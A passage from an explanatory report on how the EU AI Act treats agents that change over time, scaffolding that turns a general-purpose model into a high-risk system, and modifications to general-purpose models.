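| The company starts using the agent to choose staff for promotion | Probably substantial, because the purpose has changed |

Whether a change counts as learning therefore matters less here than whether the provider planned for it. The definition of substantial modification excludes foreseen changes, including those made by people. The label still has some effect under Article 15, where the duty to control feedback loops applies only to systems that continue to learn. Planning is harder for an agent that writes its own notes, because the provider can't list their contents in advance. The provider would have to limit what the agent may store and how far its behaviour may change.

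Scaffolding can make a system high-risk. In one of CERRE's examples, a company rents access to a general-purpose AI system and builds a tool around it, with a prompt template that ranks job applicants. This new purpose makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow, even though the model's weights haven't changed. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification also treat linked AI systems, including agents that coordinate their actions, as a single system if their combined purpose is high-risk.

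The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. According to CERRE, a company that modifies such a model, for instance by fine-tuning it, may become the provider of a new model if its generality, capabilities or systemic risk change significantly. Editing a prompt or adding a tool doesn't change the model, so these rules probably don't apply, even if the edit changes the system's behaviour more than fine-tuning would have.
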